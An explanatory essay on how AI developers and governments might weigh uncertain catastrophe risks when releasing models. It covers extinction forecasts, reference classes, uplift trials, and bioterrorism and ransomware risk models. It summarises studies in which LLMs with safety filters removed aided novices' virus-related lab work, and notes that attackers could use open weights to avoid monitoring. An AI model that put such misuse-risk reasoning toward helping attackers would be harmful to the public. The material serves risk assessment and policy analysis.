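Medicine doesn't always have base rates either. *Advancing Ethics and Policy for Healthy‐Volunteer Research through a Model‐Organism Framework* acknowledges that researchers may know very little about a drug's serious risks when they first give it to people. In London in 2006, researchers gave six volunteers the antibody TGN1412 at the same time, using a dose that had caused no observed harm in earlier tests. All six rapidly became ill enough to need intensive care. In 2016, a volunteer died in a trial in Rennes. *Reviewing the role of healthy volunteer studies in drug development* describes how the European Medicines Agency issued a guideline after the first case and revised it after the second.

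Researchers now usually start with a dose so low that they expect it to do almost nothing. *The New First-in-Human EMA Guideline* explains the revised guideline's provisions on sentinel dosing, in which one person takes the drug before the rest of the group, and staggering, in which researchers wait a set time before dosing the next person or small group. EMA's *Revised guideline on first-in-human clinical trials* (2017) also describes guidance on when to stop a study, how to review safety data as they come in, and when to raise the dose.

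None of these steps requires anyone to know the probability of harm. They limit how many people an unknown danger can reach and give researchers time to notice it. Starting with a few hundred users does the same for a hosted model. This works well for harms that show up early and on a small scale, but badly if the danger comes from one malicious user in ten million, who is unlikely to be among the first few hundred. A developer that publishes the weights on the first day can't limit access this way at all. Unlike the volunteers in a drug trial, the possible victims of a cyberattack have not agreed to take part.

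A new drug has no record of its own, but it belongs to a class of drugs that does. A review of 170 early trials of cancer drugs in children, *Risk and surrogate benefit for pediatric Phase I trials in oncology*, found that about 2% of the 4,604 patients died from drug-related causes. A doctor planning another such trial can start from that figure. One of the main disputes between people who forecast AI catastrophes and people who think such forecasts are worthless is whether advanced AI belongs to any class with a useful record.

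### The case against probabilities of extinction

The best-known statement of the second view comes from two computer scientists at Princeton, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. Their target is the use of estimates of human extinction from AI to justify government policy. Their argument, written out, is roughly this:

1. A forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only from past cases, from a theory, or by personal judgement backed by a good track record.
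2. No past cases are similar enough to extinction by AI.
3. Nobody has a theory from which to calculate the probability.
4. Forecasters' judgements differ enormously, and no track record can show whose to trust.
5. The state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.
6. Therefore governments should not restrict AI development on the strength of these probabilities.

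The first four premises are about forecasting and evidence. The fifth is a value premise, and someone who accepts everything the essay says about forecasting can still reject it.

### Whether there is a reference class

Every forecaster has to choose a reference class, the set of past cases that supplies the base rate. Car insurers might use all drivers in a city or only the young ones, and Narayanan and Kapoor guess that such choices shift the estimate by perhaps 20%, which insurers can tolerate. In politics the choice matters more. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whom they quote, observed that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement, or a forced change of currency. For extinction by AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and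 Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They accept that uniqueness is a matter of degree, but think AI extinction is much closer to unique than any political event.

The most systematic attempt to find reference classes anyway is economist Zach Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, which is about superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI). For each class, he collects several measures of how often something comparable to human extinction happened and averages them, giving more weight to those he finds more credible. These are his figures for a fifty-year period.

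| Reference class | What the figure measures | Range | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a far more intelligent species | Share of other species that die out | 0 to 67% | 6.7% |
| Inventions that seemed threatening | Chance that one causes human extinction | 0.6% to 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | Near 0 to 58.5% | 2.3% |
| AI systems to date | Chance that one kills 8 billion people | 0 to 0.10% | 0.07% |
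| Other alleged extinction threats | Chance of human extinction | 0 to 0.056% | 0.005% |

The starting estimate for human extinction caused by AGI by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how one averages the classes. Freitas-Groff calls the exercise rough and expects people to adjust these figures in light of other arguments.

The row for inventions shows how hard it is to estimate a rate for an event that has never happened. No invention has caused human extinction, so the estimate depends heavily on what the forecaster assumed before counting. After *n* inventions without an extinction, Freitas-Groff's assumption gives a probability of 0.5/(*n* + 1) that the next one causes it, which is 1% if *n* is 49. Another standard assumption, that every rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely, gives 1/(*n* + 2), or about 2%. No historical evidence favours one of these assumptions over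 the other.

Critics call this "reference-class tennis" because each side can keep choosing the class that suits it. Freitas-Groff thinks that some classes are still more plausible than others, and that it helps to see which one a person needs to reach a high or low estimate. His highest figures come from the effect of humans on other animals. Someone who finds that comparison apt has reason to be much more worried than someone who sees AGI as one more invention, and they can debate the comparison more easily than whether the probability is 7% or 4%. But this does not give a developer a single base rate. If the break-even probability is 1%, three of the five averages are reasons to withhold the system and two are reasons to release it.

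### Whether there is a theory

A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. No one has seen an asteroid wipe out a civilisation, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. Narayanan and Kapoor accept the resulting estimates because the system is purely physical.

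AI risk depends on technical progress and on how governments and companies respond, and nobody knows how to write equations for either. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power AGI would need by assuming it needs about as much as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor think the assumptions behind such estimates are far weaker than those behind the asteroid figures. The estimates are also about when AGI might arrive, not whether people would lose control of it.

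### What happened when forecasters tried

Without cases or a theory, forecasters must rely on judgement. The largest test of such judgements was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the non-profit Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were either experts on particular risks or "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. They wrote down their reasons, argued in teams, and could earn money for persuading others.

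The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Estimates also varied widely within each group. A quarter of the AI experts said 0.25% or less, and a quarter said 12% or more. From the published chart, Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that the 75th-percentile expert's estimate was at least 100 times the 25th-percentile superforecaster's. For extinction from any cause, the medians were 6% for experts and 1% for superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.

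Months of argument hardly changed the participants' views. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if the participants were carefully weighing evidence, but less so if they were looking to confirm what they already believed. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future, where events could soon prove them wrong.

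There are other reasons to be cautious about the medians. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and concern about AI extinction is common in that movement. In a separate survey of the public, asking for odds such as "1 in 1,000" instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by a factor of about a million. An employee of the institute, commenting on the announcement, expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, who were more used to thinking about probabilities. But even a thousandfold reduction would be as large as the gap between the highest and lowest averages in Freitas-Groff's table.

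### Whether a track record could help

One way to choose between a forecaster who puts the risk at 3% and one who puts it at 0.38% is to see who has been right more often. Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that this is impossible for rare events.

Two forecasters, F and G, predict many events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always states the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1%, even when the true probability is one in a million. F is the better forecaster, but the two differ on only one event in a hundred, and saying 1% when the truth is lower reduces G's score very little each time. Under the logarithmic rule, a common way to score forecasts, F's average lead is on the order of 0.01², or 0.0001 points per event. Individual scores vary much more, with a variance of about 0.1. Because random error in an average shrinks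 only with the square root of the number of events, F would need roughly a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of scoring higher. With the Brier score, which uses squared errors, F would need about a trillion.

These numbers are so large because F and G are forecasting different sets of events. If they answer the same questions, their scores cancel out wherever they agree, and about 100,000 questions are enough, though the two still agree on almost all of them. If someone could set questions only about events with a true probability below 1%, about a thousand would be enough, since G would expect ten of the events to happen and only about five would. It is therefore statistically possible to detect a forecaster who exaggerates rare risks, but it is hard to find a thousand rare events similar enough to extinction by AI that skill in forecasting them would carry over. This is the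 reference class problem again, so the fourth premise has less independent force than one would think from the trillion figure.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that forecasters tend to overestimate AI risk. People who think AI will be enormously powerful are more likely to become AI researchers. The logarithmic scoring rule also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigned zero probability to an event that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to give a higher estimate.

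Some of the tournament's short-range questions have now been answered, and in September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published its scoring of the first 38 out of 172. The main results are in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*. Superforecasters and experts had both underestimated AI progress. An AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across that result and three AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts 24.6%.

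The scoring doesn't show that the superforecasters also put the risk of extinction too low. Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about green technology, and individual forecasters in neither group beat a simple extrapolation of current trends. The institute found almost no correlation between people's short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risk. The four AI results also amount to fewer than four independent surprises, because general progress in language models raised several of the scores together. Those four results do weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's suggestion that anyone who uses these estimates should prefer the superforecasters' to the AI experts'.

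### The value premise in the argument

Even if all the claims about forecasting are right and no one can justify any particular probability of extinction, what a government should do still depends on the fifth premise, that the state has to justify limits on freedom to the people it limits. In Narayanan and Kapoor's example, restricting open releases because of a speculative danger would burden everyone who benefits from open models.

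The same premise explains why the essay lists many reasons why forecasters might overestimate the risk but sets aside the reasons why they might underestimate it, which might otherwise look like bias. The essay defends this choice on the grounds that people who want to restrict freedom rely on high estimates and therefore carry the burden of proof. Someone could accept every fact in the essay and still believe that a developer must show its product to be safe before exposing the public to it. That person would place the burden of proof on the developer and examine the reasons for underestimation instead.

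The premise is also about states, and Narayanan and Kapoor say explicitly that forecasts may be useful to companies and other private decision-makers. A company that holds back its own model isn't using state power against anyone, so their conclusion isn't a reason for it to ignore a worrying forecast.

### Why unreliable forecasts do not favour release

A person who doesn't know whether the risk is above or below 1% has no more ground for saying that it is below, so not knowing the probability is not in itself a reason to carry on. A reader made this point in a comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. Narayanan and Kapoor also write in the essay that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, which is itself a prediction about an unprecedented event with no reference class.

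If a developer maximises expected value, uncertainty about the probability of harm can even favour caution. Suppose the developer thinks the true risk of a release is equally likely to be 0.01% or 5%. The expected value depends on the average of the two, about 2.5%. If the break-even probability is 1%, the developer should withhold the model, despite a 50% chance that the risk is only a hundredth of that. Narayanan and Kapoor would object to averaging numbers that have no basis. They think this kind of calculation is dangerous because, when billions of lives are at stake, even a made-up 1% risk seems to justify drastic measures. That is a good reason to distrust such calculations, whether they favour withholding a model or releasing it.

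They recommend that governments choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. The same reader asked whether the policies shouldn't also do some good if the risk is high. A policy that does well in both cases is the best choice where one exists. Neither withholding a model nor publishing its weights is such a policy, because withholding does badly if the risk is negligible and publishing does badly if it is high.

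Forecasters who defend putting numbers on such risks usually argue that everyone in the debate is already making predictions, and that words such as "negligible" and "unlikely" mean very different things to different readers. This is a more modest claim than that the numbers are accurate. Numbers can also be misread. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15%, a figure that Narayanan and Kapoor consider about a thousand times too high for an optimist. But giving a number made the misunderstanding visible, which the word "optimist" alone would not have done.

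Defenders also value how forecasts change. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the crowd's probability that Russia would invade Ukraine was 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February 2022, when some commentators were still writing that it would not happen. Russia invaded on 24 February, so the forecast succeeded on a question with no obvious base rate. But forecasters learned the answer within about ten weeks and could watch troop movements in the meantime. An estimate of extinction by 2100 could also respond to warning signs. A government might learn something from a rise from 1% to 5% even if neither figure is reliable, but the estimate would still be a poor number to compare with a break-even probability.

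### Stating two numbers instead of one

Part of the trouble may be that a forecaster's single probability of an AI catastrophe, often called "P(doom)", combines what the evidence supports with what the forecaster doesn't know. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposes separating the two.

Lohn gives the example of a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. If someone asks for the probability of rolling a star, you might say 1/3, because one of the three sides you have seen has a star. Lohn calls the strength of the evidence for an outcome Belief. For a star it is 1/6, since you know of only one star among six sides. Plausibility is what remains after subtracting the evidence against the outcome from 1. For a star it is 4/6, since all three unseen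 sides might have stars too. The gap between Belief and Plausibility measures ignorance, and it shrinks as you see more sides.

For an AI catastrophe, an expert would divide a total of 1 between certainty that it will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). Belief is C, Plausibility is C + I, and the implied probability is C/(C + N). For the die, C is 1/6, N is 2/6 and I is 3/6, so the implied probability is again 1/3.

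Two people can then agree about the evidence for catastrophe but give very different probabilities. Lohn takes two groups from an earlier study, one concerned about AI and the other sceptical, which estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe at 25% and 0.1%. Both estimates are compatible with the same Belief.

| | Certain it happens (C) | Certain it does not (N) | Ignorance (I) | Implied probability | Plausibility |
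|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.1% | 50% |
| Concerned | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 25% | 99.85% |

On these figures, the two groups would agree that there is hardly any direct evidence for catastrophe but disagree about how much evidence there is against it. Lohn made up the split, though, and the groups' stated reasons suggest that they probably also differed over the evidence for catastrophe. To find out, he recommends that policymakers keep asking experts for a probability, but also ask separately how strong the evidence is for the outcome and how strong it is against.

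The method has its own problems, several of which Lohn raises. Experts would still be putting numbers on something they can't measure, and they have had less practice with these numbers than with probabilities. The rules for combining experts' estimates also give very different answers. Suppose two experts assign 15% and 20% to a catastrophe. If they assign the rest to ignorance, their combined Belief is 32% and the Plausibility is 100%. If they instead assign the remaining 85% and 80% to no catastrophe, one standard rule gives 4.2% for both measures. Another rule treats the experts' disagreement as ignorance, and gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. Policymakers who saw only the combined figures would need to know which rule had produced them.

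### What a decision rule does with a range

Lohn warns that Belief and Plausibility are not always lower and upper limits on the probability, especially after combining assessments from experts who disagree. When they are limits and both fall on the same side of the break-even probability, an expected-value maximiser can decide without a more precise estimate.

When the break-even probability falls inside the range, the developer needs something besides the range to decide whether to release. In the hospital example, where the break-even probability is 2.5%, suppose the evidence puts the chance of an attack between 0.5% and 6%. Release prevents 5 injuries, and in expectation it causes 1 at the lower figure and 12 at the upper, so a developer would release the model if they acted on the lower figure but withhold it if they acted on the upper one. As a compromise, the developer could give each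 figure some weight, and should then withhold the model if the upper one gets more than about 36% of the weight.

That weight expresses an attitude to ignorance, so it belongs with the decision rule among the value premises. It matters more when people know less. In the table of sceptical and concerned forecasters, both ranges begin at 0.05% and extend to 50% or more, so they include almost any break-even probability. Acting on the upper figure would then forbid nearly everything unfamiliar, because ignorance alone makes Plausibility high. Acting on the lower figure would allow a release until someone had direct evidence of a catastrophe, which might come too late to help.

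Better evidence would narrow the range of estimates for p(doom), but a developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how much that release would change the risk, which p(doom) does not measure. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay explained the difference with the asteroid example. If people are sure to deflect any large asteroid that approaches, the chance of extinction by asteroid is close to zero, but cancelling the deflection programme for that reason would be a mistake. Similarly, p(doom) already includes guesses about what every developer will release and what everyone will do to make it safe.

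## Estimating how much one release changes the risk

Nuclear engineers once faced a similar shortage of past cases. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, which estimated the chance of a catastrophic reactor failure by breaking it down into smaller failures and combining their probabilities. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) take inspiration from this study, but they explain that its methods don't transfer easily to AI because nobody can list most of the ways a general-purpose AI system can fail, as engineers can for a reactor. The European Union's code of practice calls for developers of the most advanced models to use "state of the art" risk modelling, but Jackson and colleagues say there is no agreement on what the state of the art is.

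People who estimate the risk of a release first have to decide what to compare it with. They then run trials, multiply estimates for each step that leads from an attacker to a harm, and ask experts for the numbers that nobody can measure.

### What the release is compared with

The marginal risk of a release is the chance of harm with the release minus the chance of harm under a stated alternative.

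Suppose everyone agrees that if a developer releases its new model, there is a 1% chance that amateurs will carry out a serious attack in the next year. The table shows how much of that 1% the release adds, using made-up figures for four alternatives.

| What attackers would have otherwise | Chance of an attack | Risk the release adds |
|---|---|---|
| Only what they already know | 0.1% | 0.9 points |
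| Books and search engines | 0.4% | 0.6 points |
| The same, plus AI models already public | 0.8% | 0.2 points |
| The same, plus an equally capable rival model in three months | 0.95% | 0.05 points |

In the last row, the annual risk from attackers is 0.8% for three months and 1% for the other nine, so the risk over the whole year is 0.2% + 0.75% = 0.95%. The largest figure for added risk is 18 times the smallest, even though all the figures assume the same facts.

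For a developer deciding whether to release a model, the right alternative to compare against is what would happen if it withheld the model. In this example that is the last row, which is the hardest to estimate because it depends on what other companies will do. For a regulator that could stop every developer from releasing such a model, the right alternative is the third row. The first row is rarely right for any decision, but a developer comes close to using it when it tests whether a model can answer dangerous questions and doesn't check whether a textbook also contains the answers.

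### Trials with people

An uplift trial works like a drug trial. Researchers give the model to some people, chosen at random, and compare their results with those of people who don't have it.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind on laboratory skills that could be misused. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates and had little laboratory experience. All of them could use the internet, and 77 could also use large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions, with goals but no instructions for reaching them.

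The study mainly measured how many people completed three tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence: keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus commonly used in gene therapy. Four of the 77 people with LLMs completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%).

With only nine successes in total, the trial can't show much about the size of the effect. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with LLMs cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all the tasks in a statistical model, which estimated that LLMs make success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

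People with LLMs tended to get further before failing. They were ahead at 21 of the 22 stages tracked, and 69% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without LLMs. The LLMs gave useful step-by-step instructions for that task, but for the DNA task they often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

Computer-based trials give a different impression. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to LLMs raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5% to over 17%. A developer with only this result might conclude that its model more than triples what a novice can do. The two studies used different tasks, so the difference between their results doesn't measure how hard lab work is. But an attacker who wants to make a virus has to succeed at the lab work.

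The laboratory trial also compared LLMs with the internet alone, which is the second row of the table above. To estimate the third row, researchers would have to give one group the new model and the other group the best model already available. The result also applies only to models from mid-2025, and developers have released much more capable ones since. Finally, a trial can measure whether people are able to do something, but not how many want to.

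### Multiplying the steps

A risk model combines a trial's result with everything else that has to happen before anyone is harmed. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates the yearly chance that one person or a very small group causes an epidemic with an engineered virus. Righetti was also a senior author of the laboratory trial.

He compares the present with a future in which AI has passed two capability thresholds. The first is passed when a trial finds that AI raises the share of science graduates who can make an influenza virus in a laboratory by 10 percentage points. The second is passed when AI helps them write attack plans that a panel of judges rates as satisfactory. Where the table gives two numbers, the second is for that future.

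| | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share able to make a virus | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Share of those who would get past the other obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Number per million who would try in a year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Yearly chance of an attack | 0.60% → 1.21% | 0.16% → 3.43% | 0.05% → 1.04% |

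The other obstacles include the police and the checks that companies make before selling DNA. Righetti labels this row in his tables as the share of people caught or stopped, but he defines the factor as a success rate, and his totals only make sense if it is one.

The last row comes from multiplying down each column. For biology PhDs today, 150,000 × 0.20 × 0.67 × 0.3/1,000,000 is about 0.006, or 0.6%. The three groups together give a 0.81% chance of an attack. Righetti thinks that about one attack in five would "take off" and kill at least 10,000 people, so the yearly chance of an epidemic is 0.16%. The same calculation for the future with AI gives 1.1%. His own figures, from 100,000 simulations that draw each factor from a range, are 0.15% and 1.05%. He estimates about 2,000 expected deaths a year now and 14,000 with AI, assuming no new safeguards.

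In Righetti's estimate, most of the risk today comes from people with PhDs, but with AI most of it would come from science graduates, because there are so many more of them. Part of the increase comes from assuming that twice as many people without PhDs would try if they knew that AI made success more likely, which no laboratory trial can test. If the number who try stayed the same, the chance of an epidemic would rise to about 0.7% instead of 1.1%.

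Multiplying uncertain estimates also increases the uncertainty. Suppose the share of today's science graduates able to make a virus could be anywhere from 0.3% to 3%, and the number willing to try could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.1 per million. Each range is tenfold, so the yearly chance of an attack by a science graduate varies a hundredfold, from 0.016% with both factors at their lowest to 1.6% with both at their highest.

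If the uncertainties in the two factors are unrelated, both factors are unlikely to be at the same extreme. Suppose each tenfold range covers 90% of the plausible values, which follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The 90% range for the product is then about 26-fold (10 to the power √2). If a single mistake affects both factors, the range is again the full hundredfold. For example, someone who underestimates how hard laboratory work is will overestimate how many people can make a virus, and probably also how many would try. Righetti's own 90% range for the present risk of an epidemic is seventyfold, from 0.02% to 1.4%.

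Some of this doubt does not affect estimates of how many times higher the risk becomes. If one attack in ten takes off instead of one in five, AI still raises the risk sevenfold, because the change lowers the risk with and without AI by the same proportion. But the added risk falls from about 1 percentage point to half a point. A developer needs the added risk to compare with a break-even probability, so the ratio is less useful even though it is more reliable.

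The steps are also not independent. Suppose an attack has four steps, and half of all attackers can manage each one. Multiplying the four probabilities gives a success rate of 1 in 16. But if the same half can manage all four steps, the rate is 1 in 2. To avoid this mistake, the estimator has to ask how likely an attacker is to succeed at each step after succeeding at the earlier ones.

### Asking experts for the missing numbers

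No trial or dataset shows how many more criminals would take up ransomware if AI became better at hacking. In structured expert elicitation, researchers ask several experts separately to estimate such numbers, let them discuss their reasons, and then ask again.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), from a project led by the non-profit SaferAI, uses the method to model nine kinds of cyberattack. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success to get the yearly damage. The paper starts from a baseline in which AI gives attackers no real help, estimated from incident data and case studies.

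For one of the nine, ransomware attacks on small companies, the researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The experts looked at hacking tasks of increasing difficulty from two standard tests. For each task, they estimated the value of each factor in the model if criminals had an AI that could solve it. They gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. After a moderated discussion, they answered again.

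The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities grew as the tasks got harder. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the no-AI baseline, apparently without taking it into account.

Murray and colleagues also had an LLM answer the same questions in the role of five different experts. Its probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its quantities were up to 70% lower. Because the estimates are multiplied together, two quantities that are each 70% lower reduce the total to 9% of its value (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09). The humans' estimates implied an increase in total risk that could be more than ten times as large as the LLM's.

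Given this spread, Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers for now. They hope publishing the numbers will help experts identify which factor they disagree about. The figures compare a world in which every attacker has full use of the best AI available with one in which AI doesn't help attackers at all, so they don't estimate the effect of any single release.

The Forecasting Research Institute's work on biology covers the final result as well as the steps leading to it. For *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), Williams, Righetti and colleagues asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test about fixing failed experiments, according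 to the institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. Most of the experts and superforecasters expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but the institute and its partner SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had already reached it by April 2025.

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters after that date. The median forecast for a similar outbreak was still 0.3%, well below the roughly 1.5% that the earlier answers implied. The two groups and questions were not identical, but the contrast suggests that experts are poor at predicting what they will believe once a test result is in.

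The middle half of the 77 answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a two-hundredfold range. The forecasters had also predicted the result of the laboratory trial before it came out, so one of the steps could be checked.

| Share completing all three tasks | Internet only | Internet and LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
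| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the most about the work and made the least accurate predictions, although there were only 17 of them. Even among the 15 people who predicted the trial best, the middle half of the estimates of the chance of an outbreak ranged from 0.01% to about 0.7%. Evidently, people can predict how novices perform in a laboratory and still disagree widely about the other steps.

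After learning the result, 65 of the forecasters answered again. Although most of the original group had overestimated how much the LLMs would help, only 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, while 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. They also estimated the risk if a future trial found that 25% of people succeeded with LLMs and 5% without. With this fivefold gain in laboratory success, their median estimate roughly doubled, to 0.7%. Their estimates depended much less on laboratory success than Righetti's model does, partly because they also counted accidental leaks from laboratories, which helping novices would hardly affect.

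### "Others will release it anyway"

If a rival is about to release an equally dangerous model, withholding one's own may seem pointless. The argument, written out, is roughly this:

1. If this developer withholds its model, a rival will soon release one that is just as dangerous.
2. So releasing the model adds almost nothing to the risk.
3. A developer has to answer only for the risk that its own release adds.
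4. Therefore the danger is no reason to withhold the model.

The first premise is a prediction that the rival will release a model, that it will do so soon, and that the model will be as easy to misuse as the developer's. In the table of alternatives, a rival that was certain to release in three months reduced the added risk from 0.2 to 0.05 percentage points. If there is only a 60% chance that the rival releases, the chance of an attack without the developer's model is 0.6 × 0.95% + 0.4 × 0.8% = 0.89%, and the added risk is 0.11 points, more than twice as much. The added risk would be higher still if the rival's model had good safeguards.

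Anyone who says a rival will release a model "anyway" also assumes that the rival's decision doesn't depend on the developer's. Two companies may each release a model only because they expect the other to. Both predictions then come true, but if either company had credibly committed to waiting, the other might have waited too.

Even if the first two premises are true, they don't show that the release does more good than harm, because the rival would also provide most of the benefits. Suppose that over a year, compared with the models already public, a release would prevent 10 injuries but add a 0.2% chance of an attack that injures 10,000 people. In expectation, it prevents 10 injuries and causes 20, so the developer should withhold the model. Now suppose a rival will certainly release an equivalent model in three months. The developer's release then makes a difference for only a quarter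 of the year, so it prevents 2.5 injuries and causes 5. The expected net harm falls from 10 injuries to 2.5, but the developer should still withhold the model.

The rival would have to replace a larger share of the harm than of the benefit to reverse that conclusion. This could happen if the rival's model had weaker safeguards and the developer's release drew users away from it. A developer who relies on this happening is making another prediction and should say so.

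The third premise is a value judgement. An arms dealer might sell rifles to a warlord, knowing for certain that another dealer would otherwise have sold him the same rifles that afternoon. The sale makes no difference to how many people die. Some people conclude that the dealer has done nothing wrong, or at least nothing that matters, while others think he still shares the blame for the killings.

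Cases where everyone has the same excuse give people who hold the second view a good argument. If two companies publish equally dangerous models on the same day and an attacker uses one of them, each company can truthfully say that the attack would have happened without its model. Under premise 3, neither company is then responsible for the attack. People who hold the first view can reply that one company's refusal to publish would not have protected any of the victims.

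You can find out which premise someone is objecting to by asking whether they would still object if the rival were certain to release the same model on the same day. If they would, they are rejecting premise 3, and evidence about the rival's plans won't change their mind.

### Rivals in the developers' frameworks

Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, has allowed it to relax its own requirements if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce that it is doing so and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

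OpenAI can invoke the clause only after a rival has acted, not on a forecast that one will, which removes the weakest part of the usual argument. The clause still partly accepts premise 3, because it lets OpenAI do something it would otherwise have ruled out, provided the added risk is small. But it also requires OpenAI to stay safer than its rival in every case, which a company concerned only with added risk would have no reason to promise. How large an increase counts as "meaningful" is a further value judgement.

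Anthropic's policy used to commit the company to pausing if its models became too dangerous for its existing safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, arguing that if one developer paused while others continued with weaker protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could end up less safe.

That prediction about what happens after a pause could be wrong, because rivals might slow down too, or governments might take the warning more seriously. Someone who accepts the prediction can still object to the change. If the company made the old commitment because it should not itself build something it can't make safe, what rivals do is irrelevant. But if the commitment was meant to reduce the total risk, the company should drop it once it expects that keeping it would increase that risk.

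### Downloadable weights and Kimi K3

All of these questions came up in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Moonshot first offered the model as a service and said it would publish the weights by 27 July, as Krywko (2026) reported in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. The weights were public by 28 July.

News Anyway's *China's Open-Source AI Strategy Splits Silicon Valley Over Kimi K3* (2026) describes the argument that followed. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategy, wrote that he was surprised the Chinese state still allowed the release of models this good, "given potential risks". He also complained that open-weight models discourage investment in AI, a separate objection that would apply even to a harmless model. He predicted that the US government would create regulatory doubts about Chinese models, a tactic that David Sacks, an adviser to President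 Trump, called "completely unacceptable". Sacks accused the leading closed developers of wanting the government to eliminate their competition. But according to Caixin's *开闭源之争再起* (2026), OpenAI and Google joined an open letter supporting open models, led by Nvidia's founder Jensen Huang, while Anthropic declined to sign.

Much of the debate was about how close K3 had come to the best American models. It ranked third on a test of ordinary work tasks, scoring 1,687 against the leader's 1,815. But The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that a British institute found its cyber abilities far behind those of the leading models. Someone estimating the risk of cyberattacks should use the institute's finding, because skill at office work is weak evidence of skill at hacking.

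Neither result measures how much risk publishing K3's weights added. The best American models were available only as hosted services, so an attacker who wanted to avoid a developer's monitoring would otherwise have used the best model that was already downloadable. The added risk therefore depends on how much more capable K3 was than earlier open models, regardless of how it compared with the leading closed ones.

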